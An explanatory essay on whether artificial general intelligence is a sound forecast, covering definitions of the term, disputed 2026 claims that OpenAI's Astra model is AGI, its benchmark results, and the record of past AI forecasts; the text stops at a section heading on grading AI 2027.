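# Is AGI a Well-Founded Forecast or a Speculative Theory, and How Does Treating It as Inevitable Shape the AI Industry?

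## What does AGI mean, and what exactly is being predicted?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that performs most cognitive or economically valuable work at or above human level. Several leading AI companies say they are trying to build one, and in early 2026 some of their leaders expected it within one to four years. Investors and governments now plan around such predictions, while sceptics doubt that they should be called forecasts. Outsiders have trouble judging the dispute, partly because "AGI" has several definitions, some much harder to meet than others, and partly because forecasts may refer to different events, such as the first working system in a laboratory or the economic upheaval that might follow years later.

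### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland made the earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 conference paper. *Nanotechnology and International Security* is mostly about an arms race between countries with self-replicating factories, and it introduces AGI late, as a second source of the same danger. Gubrud meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", reason with general knowledge, and can replace a person almost anywhere in industry or the military. They did not have to be conscious. He worried that a general substitute for the human brain would let countries arm faster than they ever could while relying on people, who get tired, make mistakes and sometimes refuse to fight.

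The people who made the term popular did not know of Gubrud's paper. Ben Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on human-level AI in about 2002 under the working title "Real AI". The title seemed too provocative, so Goertzel emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". The term "strong AI" already existed, but philosophers used it for a claim about whether machines really have minds, and its opposite, "weak AI", sounded insulting to people who had built working systems.

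The new name was still partly polemical. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist interviewed for Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, recalls that researchers adopted it out of frustration with projects like Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov at chess but could do nothing else. Joanna Bryson, who was also working in AI then, took it as a put-down of researchers with narrower goals, and notes that much of that narrow work later contributed to progress in machine intelligence.

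Companies adopted the term AGI gradually. OpenAI's founding statement of December 2015, quoted in the AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*, used the phrase "human-level AI". By April 2018 the company had a charter with AGI as its mission, as The Next Web reported in *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018). Its emphasis on AGI has since varied. In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published *Our principles* (2026), which still named AGI in the mission sentence but didn't define the term and used it only once more. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) summed up the change as less AGI and more about power. Five months later, OpenAI said that AGI might have arrived, or be imminent, with its new model Astra.

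### The machines in question

Most of these claims concern large language models. To train one, developers have a program repeatedly guess the next word in an enormous quantity of text, and after each round they slightly adjust the billions of internal numbers (parameters) that produce its guesses. Guessing well requires grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world, which is why Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom George Musser interviewed for *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), regards language as a gateway to general ability. Developers then train the model further, for instance by rewarding correct solutions and useful answers.

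All this takes compute, the field's term for chips, the data centres that house them, and time to use them. Developers need it to train a model and again every time somebody uses the model.

An AI agent is a model inside software that lets it search the web, run code or operate a computer. It uses the result of each step to choose the next, so it can work through a long task instead of answering a single question. Agents make progress toward AGI harder to measure because their performance depends on their tools as well as the model. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) recommend testing the whole system, tools included, though they concede that this resembles calling a person more intelligent for owning a calculator. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) are more wary of tools in *A Definition of AGI*. A model that looks everything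 up may have no reliable memory of its own, and they think observers who mistake the lookup for memory will misjudge how near AGI is. The difference may not matter to someone who only wants the work done, but it does matter to someone who wants to know whether the machine matches a human mind.

AI systems also have very uneven abilities, which the field calls jaggedness. A person who can do calculus can nearly always remember a conversation from yesterday. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. When abilities are this uneven, no single overall level can be compared with a human's, and whether a system counts as AGI ends up depending on words like "most", "every" or "typical" in the definition.

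### The main definitions

The best-known definition of AGI is the one in OpenAI's charter. Surveys of researchers ask instead about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), but they define it differently. The questionnaire for *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, 2016) defined it loosely, while the series that began with *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) defined it much more strictly. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, replaced the single threshold with a series of levels. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted human intelligence tests for their definition. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses "top-human-expert-dominating AI" (TED-AI). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the policy research organisation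 RAND, traces that term to the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt.

| Definition | Human yardstick | What would count as success |
|---|---|---|
| AGI, OpenAI charter | Humans in general | "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" |
| HLMI, loose version (*Future progress in artificial intelligence*) | A typical human | Machines can do most professions at least as well |
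| HLMI, strict version (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*) | Human workers | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply |
| Full automation of labour (same survey series) | Human workers | Machines could take over every occupation, better and more cheaply |
| "Competent AGI" (Morris and colleagues) | The median skilled adult | Equal or better performance on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills |
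| AGI score of 100% (Hendrycks and colleagues) | A well-educated adult | Mastery of ten cognitive domains |
| TED-AI (Sarma and colleagues) | The best human experts | Equal or better performance at virtually all cognitive tasks, including adapting to new ones |

A system that did four-fifths of all paid work better than people, but did the rest very badly, would count as AGI under OpenAI's charter. It would fall far short of HLMI in the strict sense, and it would not qualify as TED-AI if the remaining fifth included much cognitive work.

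Definitions of AGI also differ on whether it must do physical work. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky expected a machine that could both read Shakespeare and grease a car, and a later test, often credited to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, required a robot to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Robots remained bad at such tasks, and Mitchell told Scientific American that the common definitions then narrowed to cognitive tasks, and later to whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. The strict HLMI wording still includes physical tasks. The wording of OpenAI's charter seems to as well, although Morris and colleagues doubt that the company meant it that way, since it closed its robotics division in 2021.

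Wording can change forecasts substantially, even within a single survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* already reported a much later date for full automation of labour than for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) the gap between the two median dates was 69 years. The gap is odd because occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation at about the same time. Sarma and colleagues treat full automation as a milestone that needs deployment as well as capability, which would explain a lag, but the survey asked only about capability. They also list the gap among the framing effects that trouble expert surveys, which seems the better explanation.

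The levels proposed by Morris and colleagues are useful mainly for comparing definitions of AGI. Above the lowest levels, they grade a system by percentile among adults who have the relevant skill: "Competent" is the 50th, "Expert" the 90th, "Exceptional" the 99th, and "Superhuman" means better than everyone. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its rivals "Emerging", roughly equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better. They place the view of Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig at the same level, since the two argued that year that language models were already AGI because they were so general. OpenAI's charter definition corresponds to "Exceptional", so two people can both say "AGI" and mean systems three levels apart. Morris and colleagues don't provide a test for these levels, leaving open which tasks count and what share of them a system has to pass.

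Hendrycks and colleagues test for AGI using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists based on a century of test results. Their score gives ten broad abilities 10% each. GPT-4, from 2023, scores 27% and GPT-5 scores 57%. Both models score zero on long-term memory storage, so extending the trend between their totals would not predict when AI will gain that ability. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% with no long-term memory and be something like an amnesiac. They also say that the score does not directly predict automation.

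*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, credits them with relying on a psychological theory that they cannot revise at will. It also points out that the scorer still decides a lot, including the weights and how to adapt human tests for machines. Burnell and colleagues list ten different faculties and do not combine the scores into a total. They would give the same unpublished tasks to machines and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then report where the machine falls on each faculty. That design seems sounder, although their paper only proposes the measurements and its example profiles are hypothetical.

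People confuse AGI with several related terms. Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Musser found that recent talk of AGI often means this, even though generality and level of ability are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator, for example, is superhuman but narrow, and the first language models were barely articulate despite being general. OpenAI's web page *Our vision for the future of AGI* adds to the confusion by describing AGI as "generally smarter than humans", without mentioning work. "Transformative AI" is defined by its effects, usually a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. "Recursive AI", as Hendrycks and colleagues use the term, can carry out all AI research and development without human input, and might come before or after AGI.

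### Capability, deployment and social change

Even with a fixed definition of AGI, a predicted date can refer to different events. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages. First, some system has the capability, probably inside the company that built it and possibly without the public knowing. Next, the capability is deployed in widely used products and workflows. Finally, society starts to change, with measurable effects on productivity, employment or the balance of power between countries.

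Their example is a computer scientist who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts "no major labor impact until 2045". Suppose that in 2030 a laboratory has a system that can do an accountant's entire job better than most accountants. The computer scientist is right, but firms still have to buy the system, connect it to their records, decide who is responsible for its mistakes, satisfy regulators and reorganize other employees' work around it. If that takes fifteen years to show up in employment figures, the economist is also right, and the two never disagreed about AI.

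Most technical forecasts stop at the first stage. Morris and colleagues do so on principle, because legal and social obstacles can hold back a system that is able to do the work, and the survey question quoted in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) includes the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". How long the later stages take is a separate empirical question. American factories adopted electric power two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. AI may spread faster, since ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and Sarma and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable AI might help with its own deployment. But signing up for a chatbot is much easier than reorganising a factory, so the ChatGPT figure is weak evidence about the third stage.

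Which stage matters also depends on who is asking. A security agency has to care about the first stage, because a system that can mount cyberattacks is dangerous before anyone sells it, while a ministry of labour can usually wait for signs of the third.

### Possible, likely, inevitable

People who argue about AGI often slide between three claims that need different evidence.

The claim that AGI is *possible* means only that some machine could have general intelligence. The usual argument is that human brains already have it, and brains are physical objects. Some critics reject even this. The psychologist Alison Gopnik holds that there is "no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural", because different problems call for different abilities and some of those abilities work against each other. The journalist Will Douglas Heaven (2025), in *How AGI became the most consequential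 conspiracy theory of our time*, calls the smarter-than-human machine that can do everything "a dream, unmoored from reality". These objections have force against the idea of a mind that is good at everything, but much less against the definitions in the table, most of which require a match with human beings, who are not good at everything either. Goertzel himself concedes that no real intelligence will ever be totally general.

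The claim that AGI is *likely by some date* is a forecast. It needs a definition of AGI, a stage and a probability, and forecasters call the result a timeline. Someone can think AGI is entirely possible and still give it a 5% chance of arriving by 2035.

To call AGI *inevitable* is to claim that somebody will build it whatever companies, governments or the public decide. Someone could believe this and still expect it to take two centuries. A high probability of AGI doesn't make it inevitable, because forecasts usually depend on conditions. Müller and Bostrom told their respondents to assume that scientific activity would continue without major disruption. Sarma and colleagues largely assume that investment and technical progress will continue, and they list public backlash, tighter credit and regulation among the things that could stop them. A 90% forecast made under such assumptions means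 that AGI is likely if people keep building, and it leaves open whether they could choose to stop.

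## Has AGI already arrived?

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model that can operate ordinary computer software by itself. The company's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived."

### What Brockman and Huang said

Brockman claimed less than the headlines suggested. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that AGI no longer had any contractual effect (OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft had once depended on it) and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a New Stack report that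 Siegler (2026) quotes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

The fullest first-hand record is Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. Brockman says in it that "in some ways I would say we're into the AGI era now". He says OpenAI would cross most people's threshold "somewhere in there", whether with the previous model, Astra or the next one, but he doesn't give his own threshold. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) cites this interview for a firmer sentence, "For me personally, I do think we're there". That sentence isn't in the transcript, although it fits what Fried heard at the briefing.

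Brockman's colleagues gave other answers at about the same time. According to *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅 (Huxiu), Sam Altman said that OpenAI hadn't quite reached AGI but would have an internal system he'd be willing to call AGI by the end of 2026. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said the company was 80% of the way there. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that Altman had also called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast.

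Huang offered even less to check. According to *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴 [Wu], 2026), he wrote in his post that getting from ChatGPT to Astra had taken only four years. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) connects his claim to the more than 100,000 Nvidia chips behind Astra, with 400,000 more coming. This was Huang's second such announcement of the year. In the first, he cited the popularity of AI agents, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. The AGI Society found no definition, test or standard of evidence in either man's statement. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, accused Huang of attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat".

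### ARC-AGI-3 and its two scores

The best evidence for Astra's generality comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games run by the ARC Prize Foundation. Players get no rules or stated goal, and must learn by playing what the controls do and how to win. The foundation tested the games on about 500 members of the public, not selected for puzzle experience, and people can solve all of them. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, so it counts the actions a player needs as well as the levels completed.

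Astra has two scores because ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses, the software that shows a model the game and passes back its moves. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes both. Under the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. It scored 62.7%, at a cost of about $26,000. The Provider Adapter also keeps Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long histories so that earlier work stays usable. With this harness, Astra scored 99.9% for about $19,000.

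Astra's scores at different reasoning-effort settings help explain the gap. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, even "none". Under the Standard harness, its score ranged from 17.5% at "low" to 62.7% at the highest setting. Astra can evidently work these games out, and most of its lower score under the Standard harness seems to come from losing track of what it has already worked out. OpenAI had seen the same problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and compressing the history let that model finish all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

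The objection in Constantin's (2026) *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* is about half right. The adapter contains no knowledge of the games, and human players also remember what they were thinking a minute ago. But ARC Prize says a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions, and Astra could not. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, later reached 100%, again only with the adapter.

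The efficiency result surprised ARC Prize more. Using the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games. Astra also invented a compact shorthand for each game to record where objects were and which moves should follow. Even so, ARC Prize wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed rules and definite endings, which much of real life lacks.

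### The other proposed tests

The AGI Society, connected with the field's main conference and journal, compared Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed over the decades. It began by admitting that no test is generally accepted.

The oldest test is Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation. In the Lovelace Test, a machine has to create something that its designers cannot explain from the machine's design. For both tests, the Society lists evidence from earlier GPT models but none from Astra. The list also includes psychometric testing, which Hendrycks and colleagues used to produce their score. Their published results cover GPT-4 and GPT-5.

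The proposed Robot Student Test requires a machine to take a university degree alongside human students, and the proposed Nilsson Employment Test measures whether it can do the jobs people are paid for. Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of complex professional tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which resembles office workflows. These are its closest results to either test, but they don't show that it can hold down a job.

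Wozniak's coffee test needs a robot. The Piaget-MacGyver Room probably needs one too, since the machine must solve any problem an examiner can build from the objects in a room. The Society adds benchmarks for robots and self-driving cars. The results it cites for Astra all come from work on a computer, so they are little evidence of how Astra would do on these tests.

The Anytime Universal Intelligence Test generates new interactive environments and suits agents of very different ability, so ARC-AGI-3 is the most similar test Astra has taken. The Society also includes Atari games, the GAIA benchmark for assistants, automated scientific discovery, measures of the longest tasks an AI can complete, and the levels proposed by Morris and colleagues.

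The last entry is a list of ten difficult tasks from Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher formerly at OpenAI who is much more optimistic than Marcus. The two have a bet on the tasks at 10:1 odds, and they agreed that an AI doing eight of the ten would be strong evidence of generality. At Astra's launch, Marcus knew of no AI that had done even one, according to a passage gleem quotes in the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*.

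The Society concludes that Astra's results provide evidence on several proposed dimensions of general intelligence, but that other dimensions remain untested. It also warns against crediting one system with another's work. Within days of the launch, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Outside mathematicians had not yet examined the proposed proof. A more capable internal model had produced it, and Astra only formalised and checked it.

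### The case that AGI is here

The argument that AGI has arrived is easiest to make by starting from human intelligence. Nobody can do most jobs, and an intelligent person can be hopeless at mathematics or unable to drive. If general intelligence means attempting an open-ended range of problems and doing reasonably well at many, there is a good case that current models have it. Agüera y Arcas, who regards language as the gateway to general ability, told Musser that language and reasoning cannot be cleanly separated in these models. They can be separated in people, since brain damage may take away speech and leave mathematics or chess intact.

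In early 2026, academics similarly argued that AI already had human-level intelligence. *Why The Recent Claims Of AGI Fail*, a reply to an investment firm's claim that AGI had arrived, reports that the philosopher Edward Feser responded that the academics' definition of intelligence was too loose. His objection doesn't settle much on its own, because anyone who was already using that definition consistently is entitled to say that machines have met it.

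Astra strengthened the case that AGI had arrived because it could complete whole projects. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who had early access, found that it could do complex, meaningful work alone for days at a time. His example, which 虎嗅 retells, was a walkable online Library of Alexandria with readable scrolls and competing accounts of the library's destruction. Building it required programming, historical research, design and storytelling. Astra was also better than its predecessor at pausing to ask for information. When asked to build a job-hunting website for someone changing careers, the predecessor worked silently for over 13 minutes, while Astra paused after 20 seconds to ask which industry the person was moving into. As 虎嗅 points out, nearly all such examples come from OpenAI, its partners or people to whom it gave early access. The mathematical results are better evidence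 because OpenAI published computer-checkable proofs with its solutions to ten open problems that August.

Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses the critics of changing the standard for AGI. Marcus helped write the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which requires the abilities of a well-educated adult, but he answered Huang with the ten tasks in his bet. Some of those require Pulitzer-worthy writing or Nobel-worthy discoveries, which very few well-educated adults could produce. Forrester is right that Marcus switched to a harder standard, but it doesn't follow that Astra meets the easier one.

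### The case that it is not

Astra's weakest point is reliability. According to 虎嗅, the length of task it can complete alone falls from 12 hours to 70 minutes if the required success rate rises from 50% to 80%. Most employers would want better than 80%. 虎嗅 also describes a San Francisco shop whose AI manager fell behind on the rent, approved leave too readily and lost $62,000 in four months. The shop opened before Astra's release, so it isn't a test of Astra, but it shows how much damage an otherwise capable system can do with a few bad judgements. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model impressive and says the key question is how robust its abilities are. He expects many problems with open-ended tasks whose answers are hard to verify.

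Learning on the job is harder to judge. A new employee improves over months, but a model's parameters normally stay fixed after release, and whatever it learns during a task has to be kept in notes or stored context. Brockman told Stratechery that this is an implementation detail and that writing things down in a scratchpad works "unreasonably" well. The ARC-AGI-3 results suggest he is too quick to dismiss the problem. The Standard harness more or less tests working from a scratchpad, and with it Astra failed to earn more than a third of the points. 虎嗅 adds that the shorthand Astra invents for one game does not carry over to the next task.

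Physical work matters only under some definitions, but under those it is decisive, because Astra is software.

Other researchers doubted the claim for different reasons. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He also thinks the "general" in AGI probably rules out any single test for it. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet first. Ben Goertzel, who has used Astra, finds that it works faster than he does but does nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. Speed alone could satisfy an economic definition of AGI, so the strength of Goertzel's objection depends heavily on how the term is defined.

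People mean different things by "AGI", so they could easily go on arguing about whether it has arrived even after it has. 虎嗅's further argument that people would have stopped arguing if AGI had really arrived therefore seems wrong.

### Scoring a forecast nobody can settle

Suppose that in early 2023 someone gave a 60% chance of AGI by the end of 2026. One common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The forecaster scores 0.16 if Astra is AGI and 0.36 if it isn't. A forecast of 50% would score 0.25 in either case, so whether the forecaster did better or worse than that depends on how AGI is defined.

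The public systems of December 2026 fare roughly as follows. "Unclear" means that informed people could reasonably disagree.

| Definition or test | Met? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Generality alone (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig) | Yes, since 2023 | Models can attempt an open-ended range of tasks |
| Turing's imitation game | Probably yes | Evidence from earlier GPT models |
| AGI, OpenAI charter | Unclear | Nobody has measured "most economically valuable work" directly |
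| HLMI, loose version | Unclear | Strong on many professional tasks, unreliable over whole jobs |
| "Competent AGI" (Morris and colleagues) | Unclear | No agreed list of tasks, and a dispute over learning new skills |
| AGI score of 100% (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Probably no | GPT-5 scored 57%, with zero for storing long-term memories |
| TED-AI | No | Far too many failures at ordinary office work |
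| HLMI, strict version, and full automation of labour | No | Both include physical work |
| Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks | No | Eight successes needed, and Marcus knew of none in September |

It is unclear whether AGI has arrived under OpenAI's own definition, and the company has done little to clarify the matter. GDPval, its benchmark of economically valuable tasks, would be the obvious test, but OpenAI gave no GDPval score for its Astra model (EconoTimes, 2026). Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney doubts that any benchmark could settle the question, since what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward.

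Waiting for the answer to become obvious may not work either. 吴 reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy expects AGI to blend into existing growth so smoothly that nobody will be able to identify the turning point, even afterwards. Microsoft and OpenAI had strong financial reasons to determine when AGI had arrived, and once agreed that an expert panel would have to verify any declaration of it. In April 2026 they replaced the AGI trigger with calendar dates.

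Altman has predicted an internal system that he would be "willing to call" AGI by the end of 2026. The prediction has a deadline, but he would judge it himself, and outsiders may never see the system. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* proposes leaving the decision to an independent judge, who sets tasks that neither the machine nor a human competitor has seen before. Marcus and Brundage instead fixed the tasks and the pass mark for their bet in advance. Some people have objected that the tasks are too hard, but one of the two men will still have to admit that he lost.

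## What makes a forecast well founded, and how have past AI forecasts fared?

Marcus and Brundage set up their bet so that one of them must lose. Most predictions of AGI carry no such risk, so readers need another way to tell a well-founded forecast from a speculative theory. A speculative theory fits the known facts but has not yet passed a test it could have failed.

### Six tests

1. The target is checkable. People who disagree beforehand should be able to agree afterwards on whether the event happened.
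2. The forecaster states probabilities. "AGI by 2030" could mean 51% or 99%, and nobody can score it without knowing which.
3. A mechanism or a stable trend supports the date, and there is a reason to think that it leads to the target.
4. Independent lines of evidence agree. Three models with the same author and the same key assumptions count for less than three separate ones.
5. The forecaster, or at least the method, has a scored track record.
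6. Some observations would count against the forecast, and people could make them before the deadline.

Weather forecasts pass all six, but meteorologists have had decades of daily practice. Sarma and colleagues think AGI forecasting is closer to the early days of climate projection. Single teams or individuals built most of the influential AGI forecasting models, and outsiders have not systematically tried to reproduce the results or check the code for errors.

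The third test is the easiest to pass by accident. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) distinguishes progress that comes from grind, meaning a lot of work and money, from progress that needs a new insight. People are fairly good at predicting grind. Even video games, which take plenty of creative work, are not usually released absurdly far from their announced dates. Insight is much harder to predict, and the paper's example is solving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem. Many older AI predictions took the form "computers will match the brain's processing power in year X, so AI will arrive in year X". This argument treats AI as a matter of grind, so it works only if AI needs no new insights, which the predictors seldom tried to show.

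### Calibration and the Brier score

The score used in the Astra example, the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, is called the Brier score after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. It is most useful when averaged over many forecasts. Suppose four people forecast the same ten events, and eight of the ten happen.

| Stated probabilities | Working | Average Brier score |
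|---|---|---|
| 50% for all ten | (10 × 0.25) ÷ 10 | 0.25 |
| 100% for all ten | (8 × 0 + 2 × 1) ÷ 10 | 0.20 |
| 80% for all ten | (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) ÷ 10 | 0.16 |
| 90% for the eight that happen, 10% for the two that don't | (10 × 0.01) ÷ 10 | 0.01 |

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events occur. The person who said 80% is perfectly calibrated, since 80% of those events happened. But calibration is only part of forecasting well. That person may have known only that about four in five such events happen, while the last forecaster in the table does far better by working out which ones will.

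AGI gives forecasters no such series, because it arrives once or not at all. A forecaster who gives it a 90% chance by 2030 and is wrong will get a Brier score of 0.81, which is terrible, but even a perfectly calibrated forecaster's 90% predictions fail one time in ten. The miss would still be evidence. If a rival had said 10%, it would favour the rival by nine to one. However, this evidence would come too late for anyone deciding in 2026 whether to build a power station.

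Forecasters can instead build a record on intermediate questions, such as next year's score on a test, but Sarma and colleagues warn that someone who is well calibrated on short-term, precise questions may do badly on long-term, vague ones. Nobody knows whether the judgement of AI researchers should count for more than that of superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests. Sarma and colleagues point out that the researchers know the field but have no special skill in forecasting, while superforecasters are skilled at forecasting but have no special knowledge of AI.

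Intermediate questions also need to be ones that people with rival views would answer differently. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the example of Eli Lifland, who expects AGI fairly soon, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that it is decades away. Erdil could agree with Lifland about next year's benchmark scores, because he doubts how much benchmarks reveal about the distance to AGI. Neither would then have to change his mind if the scores rose as predicted.

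### Predictions that came too early

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. The claim had a clear target and a deadline, and it failed. Simon gave no probability, and his evidence was a handful of programs that could prove theorems and solve puzzles. These were impressive for their time but did little to show that machines were on course to do all human work. In 1958 he and Allen Newell had also predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Computers did reach that level, but Deep Blue didn't beat Kasparov until 1997, almost three decades after the deadline.

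Armstrong and Sotala wanted to know whether such mistakes were typical. They used a collection of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint when a predictor gave a range. Gaps of fifty years between experts' dates were common. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern.

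A popular explanation is that predicting a date about twenty years away makes the predictor's work sound relevant, with little risk of being proved wrong during their career. The paper also tested the theory that experts expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying, but the data did not support it. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

The paper's best-known conclusion, that experts predict no better than anyone else, rests on a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* traces the mistake to a spreadsheet column that recorded whether a prediction relied on "expert authority". Armstrong and Sotala apparently thought it recorded whether the predictor was an expert, so Ray Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks and several others appear in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong and Sotala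 accept the correction, but others still cite the original finding, as Sarma and colleagues did in 2026.

The preference for dates about two decades away mostly remained after Armstrong reclassified the predictors, with 36% of all predictions falling 10 to 25 years ahead. The share was 54% for researchers working on AGI and 27% for other AI researchers. The data were very sparse and overrepresented people keen enough to publish a date. Most of the computer scientists Donald Michie surveyed in the early 1970s seem to have expected human-level AI no earlier than 2014, but the database appears to count his whole survey as one prediction. The early record therefore shows that the most visible forecasters were overconfident, but it is much weaker evidence about the field as a whole.

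### Predictions that came too late

By 2022, forecasters were typically making the opposite mistake. That year the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and experts on various threats to humanity 172 questions, 38 of which had known answers by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities the two groups had given to AI results that later happened.

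| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score AI reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score AI reached on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score AI reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

A 2.3% forecast of something that happens has a Brier score of 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible score. The four failures are not independent, because fast improvement in language models lies behind all of them, and anyone who misjudged it would probably miss all four. The forecasters were also far too optimistic about cheap green hydrogen and machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general.

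Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. As individuals, neither group beat two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue". Many of the questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, for which such rules tend to do well, but the result still weakens the case for overruling a steady trend on the strength of expert judgement.

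The institute also hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run views to trust. It found essentially no correlation between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and the probabilities they gave for various catastrophes by 2100.

People who already expect fast progress have predicted AI benchmark scores more accurately, at least one year ahead. Epoch AI scored forecasts for 2025 from 421 people, recruited mainly through a newsletter and social media. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. They were a little too optimistic about a programming benchmark and much too pessimistic about a cybersecurity benchmark.

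The forecasters did worse on AI's effects outside the laboratory. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the companies reached $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. Those who expected AGI-like systems by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected them later, so a year of results did little to settle which group was right.

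Experts may also have underestimated AI in research mathematics. In the late summer of 2025, the institute's standing panel, LEAP, asked 277 experts whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems of which only one had been solved. The median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027 and 20% by 2030, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. Events with a 10% chance do happen, and some panellists gave low estimates because the prize rules impose a two-year wait. But if the proof holds, the experts underestimated AI, as the forecasters of 2022 did.

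### Grading AI 2027

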